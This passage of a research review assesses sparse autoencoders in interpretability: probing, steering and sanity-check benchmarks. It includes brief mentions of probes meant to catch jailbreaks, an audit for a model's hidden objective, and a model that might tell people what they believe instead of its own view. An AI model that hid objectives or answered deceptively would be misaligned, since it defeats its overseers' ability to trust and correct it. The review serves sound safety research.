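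The autoencoder probes may have done worse than the dense probe because the team had trained the original autoencoders on ordinary text, which might contain few concepts specific to conversations with a chatbot. The team tested this by training autoencoders on chats, both from scratch and by continuing the training of existing ones. Both methods improved the probes but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

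They also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. These probes can use every dimension, so if they do worse than probes on x, the autoencoder must have discarded something useful. The table shows how much performance fell.

| Autoencoder | Training data | New data, same distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
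| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses were negligible on familiar data, but out-of-distribution they were about 27 times as large for the original autoencoder and 16 times as large for the other. Researchers usually measure reconstruction error as an average over familiar text, so they could miss the losses that matter for guarding against new jailbreaks.

Since the dense probe was almost perfect, autoencoders could hardly beat it, and the test could show only whether they came close. Smith and colleagues would still have counted a score near the baseline's as encouraging if the method worked in a noticeably different way. They also pointed out that the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the team had used latents to clean the data. One latent that separated the two training sets well turned out to respond to question marks, which appeared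 only in the harmless examples. Removing such differences kept them from misleading the dense probe too. The team thought they could probably have found the problems by other means, but did not show this for their own data.

The result does not show why the autoencoders fell short. The team suggested that they might lack important directions or represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, or that harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts. In that last case, even a perfect autoencoder might fall short. Marks, who had worked on using autoencoders to remove bias from classifiers, pressed this objection in the discussion that followed.

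### The decision to deprioritise

After these results the DeepMind team announced a pause in its basic research on sparse autoencoders. A member of the team told Marks that the decision did not rest on the harmful-intent experiment alone, and the post says the same. Other researchers had found that autoencoders did worse than baselines at steering a model's behaviour and at removing dangerous knowledge from it. Known defects had also accumulated, such as one latent firing in place of another on some inputs. The few clear successes involved somewhat artificial problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which an autoencoder can probably capture easily.

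Smith and colleagues reasoned that a single failure was weak evidence, because any one task might suit autoencoders badly, but that if autoencoders were a major advance in interpretability, good uses should have been easier to find. This is a judgement about where to spend research time, and it needs less evidence than the claim that the method doesn't work. They said autoencoders were not useless and expected them to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. They advised researchers who continued working on autoencoders to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding why autoencoders failed at downstream tasks.

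### Where the two metrics come apart

Better reconstruction had not brought better probing across eight designs. This is suggestive, but those designs differed in many ways at once. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite that became the standard for the field, later compared autoencoders more directly. It includes Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries so that a small set of latents must work without the rest. These separated concepts from one another far better than other designs did, though their reconstruction was slightly worse.

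Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, provided a cleaner comparison by changing only how the encoder scores its latents. An ordinary encoder multiplies the activation x by a weight vector w for each latent, and the result grows both with the alignment between the two vectors and with the length of x. However, most modern language models rescale an activation before the next layer reads it, so its length has little effect on what the model computes. Naihin and Stambler argued that latents were being wasted on detecting long activations. Their score for a latent is, up to a constant scale,

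s(x) = ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + b

With a = 1 this is the ordinary score, and with a = 0 it depends only on direction. The learned value of a was about 0.26 when all latents shared one value and averaged about 0.08 when each had its own.

They trained the autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens, and averaged the results over three training runs:

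| Encoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of single-latent probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| Cosine, shared a | 0.769 | 0.808 |
| Cosine, separate a for each latent | 0.771 | 0.813 |

The three autoencoders are indistinguishable by reconstruction error, yet the best single latent is about 14 percentage points more accurate with the new encoders. Much of the gain came from recognising languages and programming code, but about 9 points remained without those tasks. On sentiment, the ordinary encoder was better by 3.5 points. A third metric tested whether one language model could predict the behaviour of latents from another model's descriptions of them, and about a fifth of the latents passed for every encoder. Ranking the three by reconstruction error would have missed a large difference in how well single latents match human concepts. The experiment compares autoencoders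 only with each other, so it does not show that they now beat dense probes.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) explains mathematically why this can happen. Squared error adds up the errors in all directions, so it does not show which directions were distorted. The paper constructs two reconstructions of the same small set of activations, both with a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per example. One distorts only the first coordinate and the other only the second. A probe that depends on the first coordinate gives different predictions on the first reconstruction but works as before on the second.

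For larger models Deshpande measures the damage through ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of X are n activations, the probe's predictions for any set of target values y are

K_X y, where K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distortion for that target is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², the squared difference between the predictions of a probe trained on the original activations and one trained on the copy. He added an estimate of the average distortion over many random targets to the autoencoder's training loss. The "decoder" in his title is this probe, and not the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds the activation.

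In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model, the extra term reduced distortion by 10.6–11.4%, while reconstruction error changed by no more than about 0.3%. Deshpande had fixed the weight of the new term beforehand on separate data. Some targets became harder to predict, however, and in a test on another small model, Pythia, probes that used only a few latents did not improve. Information can therefore survive in the copy as a whole without being concentrated in a few latents. The DeepMind team's probes had done worse both on the copy and when they used only a few latents, and Deshpande's result suggests that fixing one problem need not fix the other.

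Reconstruction and probing sometimes agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction and single-latent probing were both close to their final level with small amounts of data, but the latents themselves were not. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the version trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. Good scores on either metric could therefore mislead a researcher who wants a reliable catalogue of concepts. Chanin tested benchmark scores on artificial data with known concepts and found that probing accuracy followed the true quality of an autoencoder fairly well but stopped improving before quality did.

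Some researchers still present reconstruction as their main result but limit what they claim from it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports improved reconstruction for a new design and uses probing accuracy on eight tasks only to check that the latents have not become worse. The paper explicitly makes no claim of better interpretability.

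## Sparse autoencoders: the reply that probing was the wrong test

Researchers turned from reconstruction error to probing because they wanted a metric that was harder to do well on by accident. When sparse autoencoders did badly on probing, some of their colleagues replied that it was the wrong metric too. Their main argument is about what autoencoders are for, and it doesn't depend on any fault in the datasets or baselines.

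An autoencoder is trained without labels, so at best it learns the concepts that the language model itself uses. People choose the labels in a probing benchmark, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a headline ran on the front page, and the model may have no concept that matches them. A dense probe can still score well by combining many loosely related signals, but a probe on a few latents cannot. So even an autoencoder that had found every concept in the model could lose to a dense probe, which makes losing weak evidence about an autoencoder's quality.

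The statements about training and labels are true, but it is less clear how often a model's concepts differ from human ones and how many of the bad results this difference can explain.

### How a perfect autoencoder could lose

A commenter under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave the most detailed version of the argument. The commenter imagined an autoencoder with no reconstruction error, in which every latent had a clear meaning and pointed exactly along one of the model's concepts. With one of these for each part of a model, researchers could trace how the model works, though laboriously. Yet the commenter doubted that such an autoencoder would do well on the 113 datasets. For some tasks, the model may not represent the relevant concept as a direction at the single layer that Kantamneni and colleagues probed, and for others it may not do so at any layer. Gemma-2-9B probably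 doesn't represent whether the second half of a prompt follows from the first unless asked to. A complicated concept may also consist of many simple ones, too many for a sparse probe to include. In all these cases, the baselines can still get a decent score by combining weak clues.

Some algebra shows how far this excuse reaches. If the autoencoder's copy of an activation is exact, then

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

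where z_i is the value of latent i, d_i is the direction that the decoder assigns to it, and b is a constant vector. A dense linear probe with weights w then gives the score

w·x = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the latents. A probe that could use every latent of a perfect autoencoder could therefore reproduce any linear probe on the activations. It need fall behind only when the experimenter limits the number of latents. If a concept depended equally on 400 latents, a probe with 16 would use 4% of them and one with 128 would use 32%.

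The argument therefore applies to sparse probes but not to dense probes on the autoencoder's copy, because a perfect autoencoder's copy would be identical to the original. The DeepMind team also trained dense probes on the copy, and they did noticeably worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. The team's autoencoders had therefore lost information that mattered for the task, whatever concepts the model uses.

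A respondent in the thread, who had hoped that autoencoders would be more broadly useful, conceded that the results matter little to anyone who only ever wanted them for unsupervised discovery, but added that if autoencoders faithfully capture the model's concepts, and those are not the concepts people need, they are much less useful in practice. The commenter then asked for a fairer test that applied each method at a range of layers. The respondent agreed that using one layer favours dense probes somewhat, but did not expect the change to make a big difference. The commenter's objection is sound, since the choice of layer would be a flaw whichever method had won, and researchers could settle it by repeating the experiment at other layers.

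In the thread where Marks made his case against the DeepMind experiment, another commenter illustrated the mismatch with a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs subtly from his own. Learning their idea will help him predict what they do, but may not help much if he wants them to fight honourably by his standards. Similarly, an autoencoder might find a concept that correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it, but there would be no particular reason for a sparse probe on that concept to generalise better than a dense one. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. An autoencoder's failure on this test couldn't be attributed to human labels. But a dense probe could be trained on the same behaviour and would still have more information to work with, so people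 could still dispute what a narrow loss for the autoencoder showed.

### What the DeepMind experiment was supposed to show

The DeepMind team's decision to pause its autoencoder research led to a public exchange about which claim the experiment had tested. Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher, said the decision confused him. He cared more about the goal than the details of any method, and was excited by unsupervised learning, which he regarded as the only way to learn something new. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team answered that researchers had originally hoped autoencoders would find concepts they didn't know to look for, represent each concept crisply, and ideally decompose a model's activations completely. Nanda said that finding unknown concepts was still promising but was a weaker claim on its own, and that his team had tested the other claims. A crisp and complete decomposition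 should have done better at recognising harmful requests.

Marks denied that the experiment tested those claims. He expected that, even if autoencoders split activations perfectly into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes on those latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He said this might well have been true and was glad someone had checked, but he did not see it as really a claim about autoencoders. He thought its failure should lower expectations for interpretability in general, though in a setting where he saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

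Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of all the failures and defects behind the team's decision. He also stressed that autoencoders fell far short of dense probes. He would have been happy if they had come close, but a large gap implied that they had not found the right concepts. Perhaps harmful intent was not a real concept in the model, or perhaps the autoencoders were poor. Either way, he thought, a method that people justify by its usefulness ought to work on a task they care about.

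Marks is right about the logic, as the algebra above confirms. A complete decomposition guarantees that a probe using all the latents can match a dense one, but it does not guarantee that a probe using five can. Nanda's point about the gap is reasonable, though it depends on how many latents the probe uses. Single latents did badly, but Smith and colleagues also reported that probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, and that the remaining shortfall was mainly on unfamiliar data.

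Marks also described an experiment he would accept, in which a person reads the latents' descriptions and decides which ones the classifier may use, instead of forcing the probe to use only a few. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something close to this. They pruned irrelevant latents from three failing probes, but this recovered much less performance than the probes had lost. Three probes are too few to settle the matter, but they are evidence from a test similar to the one Marks proposed, and the result isn't encouraging.

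Later in the discussion Marks acknowledged that people had had different target claims in mind from the start. Many had seen autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He agreed that they should now think much less of autoencoders. His own view was that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He cited his own statements from April 2024 and earlier to show that he held this view before the bad results. This makes the reply stronger coming from him than from someone who had promised a complete catalogue of a model's concepts.

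### The team's competing explanations

The DeepMind researchers had predicted that sparse autoencoders would win on out-of-distribution data. They wrote only after that prediction failed that they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal autoencoder should beat a linear probe there. They reasoned that a probe can learn three kinds of pattern. Noise exists only in the training examples, and enough data will remove it. Spurious correlations hold across the original datasets but break on new ones. True signal holds everywhere. Dense probes and probes on several latents had both done nearly perfectly on familiar data, so noise was not the problem. The dense probe was better at favouring true signal over spurious correlations.

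The team offered four explanations and guessed that a mixture of them was at work.

| Possible explanation | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent does not reduce to a few simple concepts | Even a perfect autoencoder would fail with a sparse probe |
| It does, but the latents capture those concepts imprecisely | Better training might solve the problem |
| Some of the directions needed are missing from the autoencoder | Better training might solve the problem |
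| Latents represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones | Removing misleading latents might help |

Only the first explanation supports the reply, and the team saw two possible readings of it. If autoencoders work as intended and still don't isolate a concept as important as harmful intent, the method could have a fundamental problem. Alternatively, harmful intent might be a vague category that depends on its labelers' values, in which case the fault lies with the label. The team found the second reading hard to reconcile with the dense probe's success on unfamiliar data.

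Further training on chats had closed part of the gap, which is some evidence for missing directions. The team had also used latents to clean the data, which is much of what the last explanation recommends, and the cleaning helped the dense probe as well. None of this shows clearly which explanation is right, and the team concluded only that the result was a bad sign for the practical use of autoencoders.

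The original prediction still matters because it records what people who had built autoencoders thought a good one should do, before they knew the result. Their later doubts about the test may be correct, and they did not use them to withdraw the negative result. But a critic can fairly ask whether, if the real autoencoders had won, many people would have suggested that a perfect one could lose.

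### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) drew a general rule from this dispute in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They argued that the negative results concern tasks in which the concept is an input, while in the tasks where autoencoders have done well it is an output. When the concept is an input, a researcher names it first and then uses a method to detect it, steer the model towards it, or make the model forget it.

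The first of their two main examples was hypothesis generation. Researchers start with many texts and a number attached to each, such as news headlines and their engagement, and look for concepts that predict the number. They train an autoencoder on embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts, then select the latents that predict the number and ask a language model to describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines on a certain subject get more engagement. According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models, counting short phrases, or selecting directly from the embeddings. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

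The other example was Anthropic's work on how a language model reaches its answers, which used a close relative of the autoencoder. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active when the model finished the first line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers then confirmed this with causal interventions. When the model added 36 and 59, they found latents for a units digit of 5 and for sums of roughly 40 and 50. A person would be unlikely to think of these concepts in advance and write labels for them.

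Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by what each task requires. An autoencoder's copy of an activation contains less information than the original, which hurts detection. Prompting is a strong way to steer because developers already train language models to follow instructions. Neither probing the original activations nor prompting produces a list of candidate concepts. Errors also matter less in discovery. If a latent for protests misses some headlines about protests, a researcher can still check directly whether such headlines get more engagement, whereas a detector with the same flaw would miss cases it is meant to find.

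Peng and colleagues' account is plausible, but they constructed it after the results were known, and the results don't divide as neatly as they suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues' search for faults in datasets was a discovery task, yet a simple baseline matched the latents. Conversely, the successful work on regular expressions dealt with a concept its designers had named in advance. The same five people wrote the hypothesis-generation study and the position paper, so the study is also less independent than it may appear.

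Peng, Movva and colleagues changed the wording of their claim between versions. The 2025 title ended with "Not to Act on Known Concepts", and the abstract claimed that this distinction "cleanly" separates the negative results from the positive ones. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, the version accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026, drops both that phrase and the word "cleanly". Its abstract also replaces "while" with "even if" before saying that autoencoders may be less effective on known concepts, and calls them "especially powerful" tools for discovery instead of "powerful" ones. The newer abstract is therefore more cautious about the method's weakness on known concepts, but makes a stronger claim about its value for discovery. The caution is justified because the 2025 version already acknowledged that better techniques might make autoencoders more competitive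 at acting on known concepts. The stronger claim about discovery needs evidence from comparisons with good baselines.

### What failure at discovery would look like

Autoencoders could fail at discovery if methods that use less compute found the same concepts, or if hypotheses drawn from them didn't hold up on new data. They could also miss something that researchers had deliberately hidden. Researchers can measure all of these failures, so judging autoencoders on discovery instead of probing need not put them beyond criticism. Some of the comparisons already exist.

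| Task | Use of autoencoders | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden objective in a model (Anthropic's auditing game) | Search the latents for clues | Semantic search | The baseline did well |
| Find faults in labelled datasets | Inspect the latents that separate the classes | Inspect a logistic regression probe | Similar results |
| Remove gender bias from a classifier of biographies | Switch off latents related to gender | Delete gendered words | The baseline did well |
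| Find what predicts a number attached to texts | Describe the predictive latents | Prompting, topic models and others | Autoencoders did better |

Marks raised the first three cases himself, although two came from his own research. He thought that a strong baseline shows both that the task was less impressive evidence for autoencoders than it had seemed and that interpretability beats simpler methods less often than people thought. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, showed mainly that people can understand a model's training data without looking inside the model, though an auditor without that data couldn't use it this way. Logistic regression on activations is arguably an interpretability technique when researchers inspect the direction it learns, so its success shifts credit from autoencoders to other interpretability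 methods.

The dataset comparison gives autoencoders a slight advantage. Kantamneni and Engels suggested that a benchmark with a short time limit might favour autoencoders, because the latents had saved them effort. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether linear probes alone would ever have led them to the question marks. A controlled study could test these claims about researchers' time by giving two groups the same faulty dataset and different tools.

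Removing gender bias does not fit Peng and colleagues' division. In the experiment by Marks and his collaborators, the researchers already knew that gender was misleading the classifier. Marks was impressed that they could remove its influence without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. He estimated that only about 35% of the value of interpretability would come from discovering unexpected problems, and expected most of the rest to come from cases like this, in which no available data isolate the unwanted part of a model's reasoning. His example was a model that might be telling people either what it believes or what they believe, when both give the same answer on all the available data. Deleting gendered words works for biographies because gender shows up in particular words. Marks admitted that the baseline's success made him less confident that his method would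 work on harder problems, but he still thought the argument for it was sound. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise in practice, since researchers who put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability could probably separate the concepts.

Some defenders had also become more modest about autoencoders' value for discovery. One participant compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but draw odd boundaries that people must correct by hand. The participant thought it was unclear whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor compute-intensive training beforehand. Marks largely agreed with this participant.

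### Steering: a reply that accepted the benchmark

Steering led to a different kind of reply. To steer a model with an autoencoder, researchers increase the value of one latent while the model writes, so that increasing a Golden Gate Bridge latent makes the model mention the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of getting a model to include a concept. It tested two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B models, with 500 sampled concepts per layer. Because the concepts came from descriptions of the Gemma Scope autoencoders' own latents, the perfect-autoencoder argument has less force here.

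For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues used half of them to choose how strongly to steer and the other half for scoring. A second language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The score was the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response's score is 0 if any of its ratings is 0. For example, a response that keeps mentioning the bridge in fluent sentences but ignores the instruction scores 0, although the ordinary mean of its ratings would be 1.33. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoders were not competitive at this, nor at detecting concepts on a test that included texts using the right word in the wrong sense.

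Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blamed poor steering on the choice of latents. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, but a latent that responds to a concept in the input need not produce that concept in the output. In Gemma, one latent at layer 8 fired strongly on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on the concept, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". Turning up a latent at layer 22 that promotes "hair" made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair. Few latents both responded to inputs and drove outputs. The first kind was common in early layers and the second in later ones.

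They measured the second ability with an output score. For each latent they listed the 20 words or word fragments that its decoder direction most directly promotes. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," turned the latent up strongly and calculated

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the probability of the listed word that the model now ranks highest, r is its rank among all |V| entries in the vocabulary, and a small r means a high place. The output score is this value minus the same value without the intervention. It needs no labelled examples of the concept, so the method remains almost as cheap as before. Discarding latents with low output scores raised the average number of listed words in the steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding latents at random did not help. That result is partly circular, because both the filter and the metric count the same 20 words.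 AxBench provided a more independent check.

Arad and colleagues reported these scores on AxBench for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
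| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reply kept AxBench's dataset and score, which makes it easier to assess than a reply that proposes a new metric, but it compared the methods on different sets of concepts. Arad and colleagues averaged only over the latents that passed their filter, while the figures for the other methods came from Wu and colleagues and covered all the concepts. A user who asks for a concept whose latent fails the filter gets no steering. If half the concepts passed and the rest counted as 0, since an unsteered model will rarely mention the requested concept, the score would fall from 0.546 to 0.273, below the autoencoder's score without a filter. A fairer comparison would score every method on the same concepts, either the full set or only those that passed.

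The filter also explains less of the improvement than the headline suggests. Arad and colleagues' autoencoder scored well above the one in AxBench even without the filter, so something else in their set-up must have helped. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain over AxBench's figure came before any filtering. They describe their layer 20 result as 90.7% of the best comparable method, but that is the ratio to LoRA's score, and the ratio to ReFT-r1's is about 87%. At layer 31 their autoencoder beat ReFT-r1. Prompting still scored about twice as high at both layers, so their evidence shows that AxBench underestimated autoencoders but does not overturn its ranking of prompting above them.

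Later work has continued to improve the choice of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They found that autoencoders can come close to LoRA's performance when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. But supervision takes away some of the appeal of a method that learns concepts without labels, and LoRA scored only a little over half as much as prompting on Gemma-2-9B. They also report that a version using only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure chose latents that caused the behaviour their labels described.

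Choosing latents remains a problem when researchers steer with many at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents on three tasks and found that adding more top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering with any ranking method. Beyond a certain number, latents with little or even harmful effect outweighed the useful ones. Rankings based on activity statistics therefore don't reliably find the best latents for steering, even among those they rank highest.

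## Checking the metrics for sparse autoencoders against random baselines and known answers

The argument over probing stayed open because nobody knew what score a good autoencoder should get. Researchers can make more progress by testing the metric itself. A high score is weak evidence of quality if a deliberately bad autoencoder also gets one, and a low score is weak evidence of failure if an autoencoder built to be perfect also gets one. Several groups ran these checks in 2025 and 2026, and most of their results cast more doubt on the earlier successes of autoencoders than on the earlier failures.

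### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in the usual way but held some of the weights at or near random values. Training can find a model's concepts only by adjusting the encoder, which sets when each latent is active, and the decoder, which sets its direction. An autoencoder that can't adjust these weights should therefore do much worse on any metric that tracks concepts.

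The team built three baselines. The "frozen decoder" gives every latent a fixed random direction, while the encoder learns normally. The "frozen encoder" makes each latent respond to a fixed random pattern, and training sets only its threshold and direction. The "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move a little, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The idea for the third baseline came from an ordinary training run. After 5% of the training, the variance explained had reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they had started.

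The autoencoders had 73,728 latents each and trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B over 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK, a common design, with about 160 latents active per token.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of single-latent probes | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
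| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing score comes from a test called RAVEL. For example, researchers take a statement about Paris, replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

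The team also scored interpretability automatically. One language model described a latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained autoencoders. But their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The frozen decoder came closest to the trained autoencoders on probing but did poorly on causal editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder did well on editing but fell further behind on probing, where guessing would score 0.5.

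Statistical tests support a more modest claim. Across two designs and three model layers, trained autoencoders significantly outscored the frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, but some of those baselines were very weak. Against the strongest baseline in each of the six set-ups, the trained autoencoder's lead was significant only once on probing and never on editing. Three runs are too few to detect a small difference reliably, and choosing the strongest of five baselines after seeing the scores biases the comparison in the baselines' favor. At layer 19, every autoencoder scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, even the fully trained ones. The test apparently had nothing to detect there, so the similar scores of trained and random autoencoders are weak evidence about either.

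The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Suppose r is a latent's random starting direction and f is the direction of a real concept, nearly perpendicular to r. The latent may then move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, as the rule requires, and of about 0.6 with f. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The team calculated that a latent under this rule has practically no chance of lining up with a given concept to within 0.8, which is true, but it can still learn to point a good way towards one. Tightening the rule to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with f to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this slack.

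Chanin shuffled the decoder of one Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Probing accuracy hardly changed (0.857 against 0.858) and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both metrics use only the encoder's output. The causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder and a normally trained encoder is therefore a weak control for probing and automated interpretability.

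Randomising the encoder is the better control for these metrics, and it gives a larger gap. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Chanin built an autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to have as many active latents as the trained one. Its probing accuracy with five latents was 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained autoencoder, and its interpretability score was 0.694, against 0.790. The metrics do distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one, but Chanin points out that someone who saw only the 0.744, which came from tens of thousands of random patterns, might take it for a weak but genuine success.

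Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines beside it and report the gap on each metric separately. This takes little enough compute to be reasonable, and the results can count against a new design as easily as for it.

A random autoencoder can score 0.69 on probing, so a good probing score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts. The random baselines don't change the result that dense probes outperform autoencoders, because that result compares two methods on the same task.

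### Interpretability scores for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They used openly available Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the ordinary model and on versions with random weights. One version kept the trained vectors that represent individual tokens and randomised everything else. Another was the model as it was before its first training step. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its activations should contain no abstract concepts.

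The team scored 100 latents from each autoencoder with fuzzing, in which a language model reads a latent's description and judges whether the tokens marked in a text activate that latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared scored near chance, which shows that the test can give low scores. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

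Other interpretability researchers accepted the result but blamed the scoring pipeline. A model with random weights still turns the same token into much the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that is active only on "span", for example. The description "active on the word 'span'" is correct and very easy to apply, so the latent gets an excellent score. Anthropic had already trained an autoencoder on a randomised one-layer model in 2023 and found many such single-token latents, as well as others its researchers couldn't interpret.

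The measurements in Heap's own study support this explanation. For each latent, the team worked out what share p_t of its total activation fell on each token t, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A latent's entropy is 0 if it is active on only one token and high if its activity is spread evenly over many. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't show the same rise. The autoencoders had learned different things from the two kinds of model, but the average interpretability score didn't reflect this difference.

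The reply is a good one, but if single-token latents inflate the score for a random model, they inflate it for a trained model too. Heap and colleagues note that a considerable proportion of latents in trained models also respond to only one or a few tokens. A high average score for a trained autoencoder is then weaker evidence than it seemed when researchers first reported such scores, and a small improvement from one design to the next may reflect a change in the number of these latents.

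Successes that don't depend on average interpretability still count as evidence. Peng and colleagues counted statistically significant hypotheses, and a hypothesis doesn't become significant just because it is easy to describe. Causal interventions confirmed the finding about the rhyming couplet.

### An autoencoder that would fool an average

The DeepMind team had described a different flaw in the same metric in its post on the harmful-intent experiment. Researchers usually score a random sample of latents for interpretability and take the average, so a latent active on one token in two counts as much as a latent active on one in a million. Smith and colleagues imagined an autoencoder that would score well because of this. Most of its latents each respond to a particular pair of neighbouring tokens, so they are easy to describe. The remaining latents together reconstruct the whole activation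 but mean nothing to a human reader.

Suppose an autoencoder has 99,000 latents for token pairs, each scoring 0.9, and 1,000 uninterpretable latents, each scoring 0 and active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.891. But at any point in a text, about 500 uninterpretable latents are active and at most one token-pair latent is, so almost everything the autoencoder does with a given sentence is unexplained.

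The team's remedy was to weight each latent's score s_i by its frequency f_i, the share of tokens on which it is active:

S = Σ f_i s_i / Σ f_i

In the example this comes to 0.9/501 at most, or about 0.002. A researcher would notice such an extreme autoencoder anyway, because 500 active latents per token is far from sparse. Milder cases are harder to spot. The team found that two popular designs, JumpReLU and TopK, both learn latents that are active on a large share of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. The usual sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the average number of active latents. A dictionary with a few very frequent latents and many rare ones gets the same penalty as a dictionary of moderately frequent ones with the same average.

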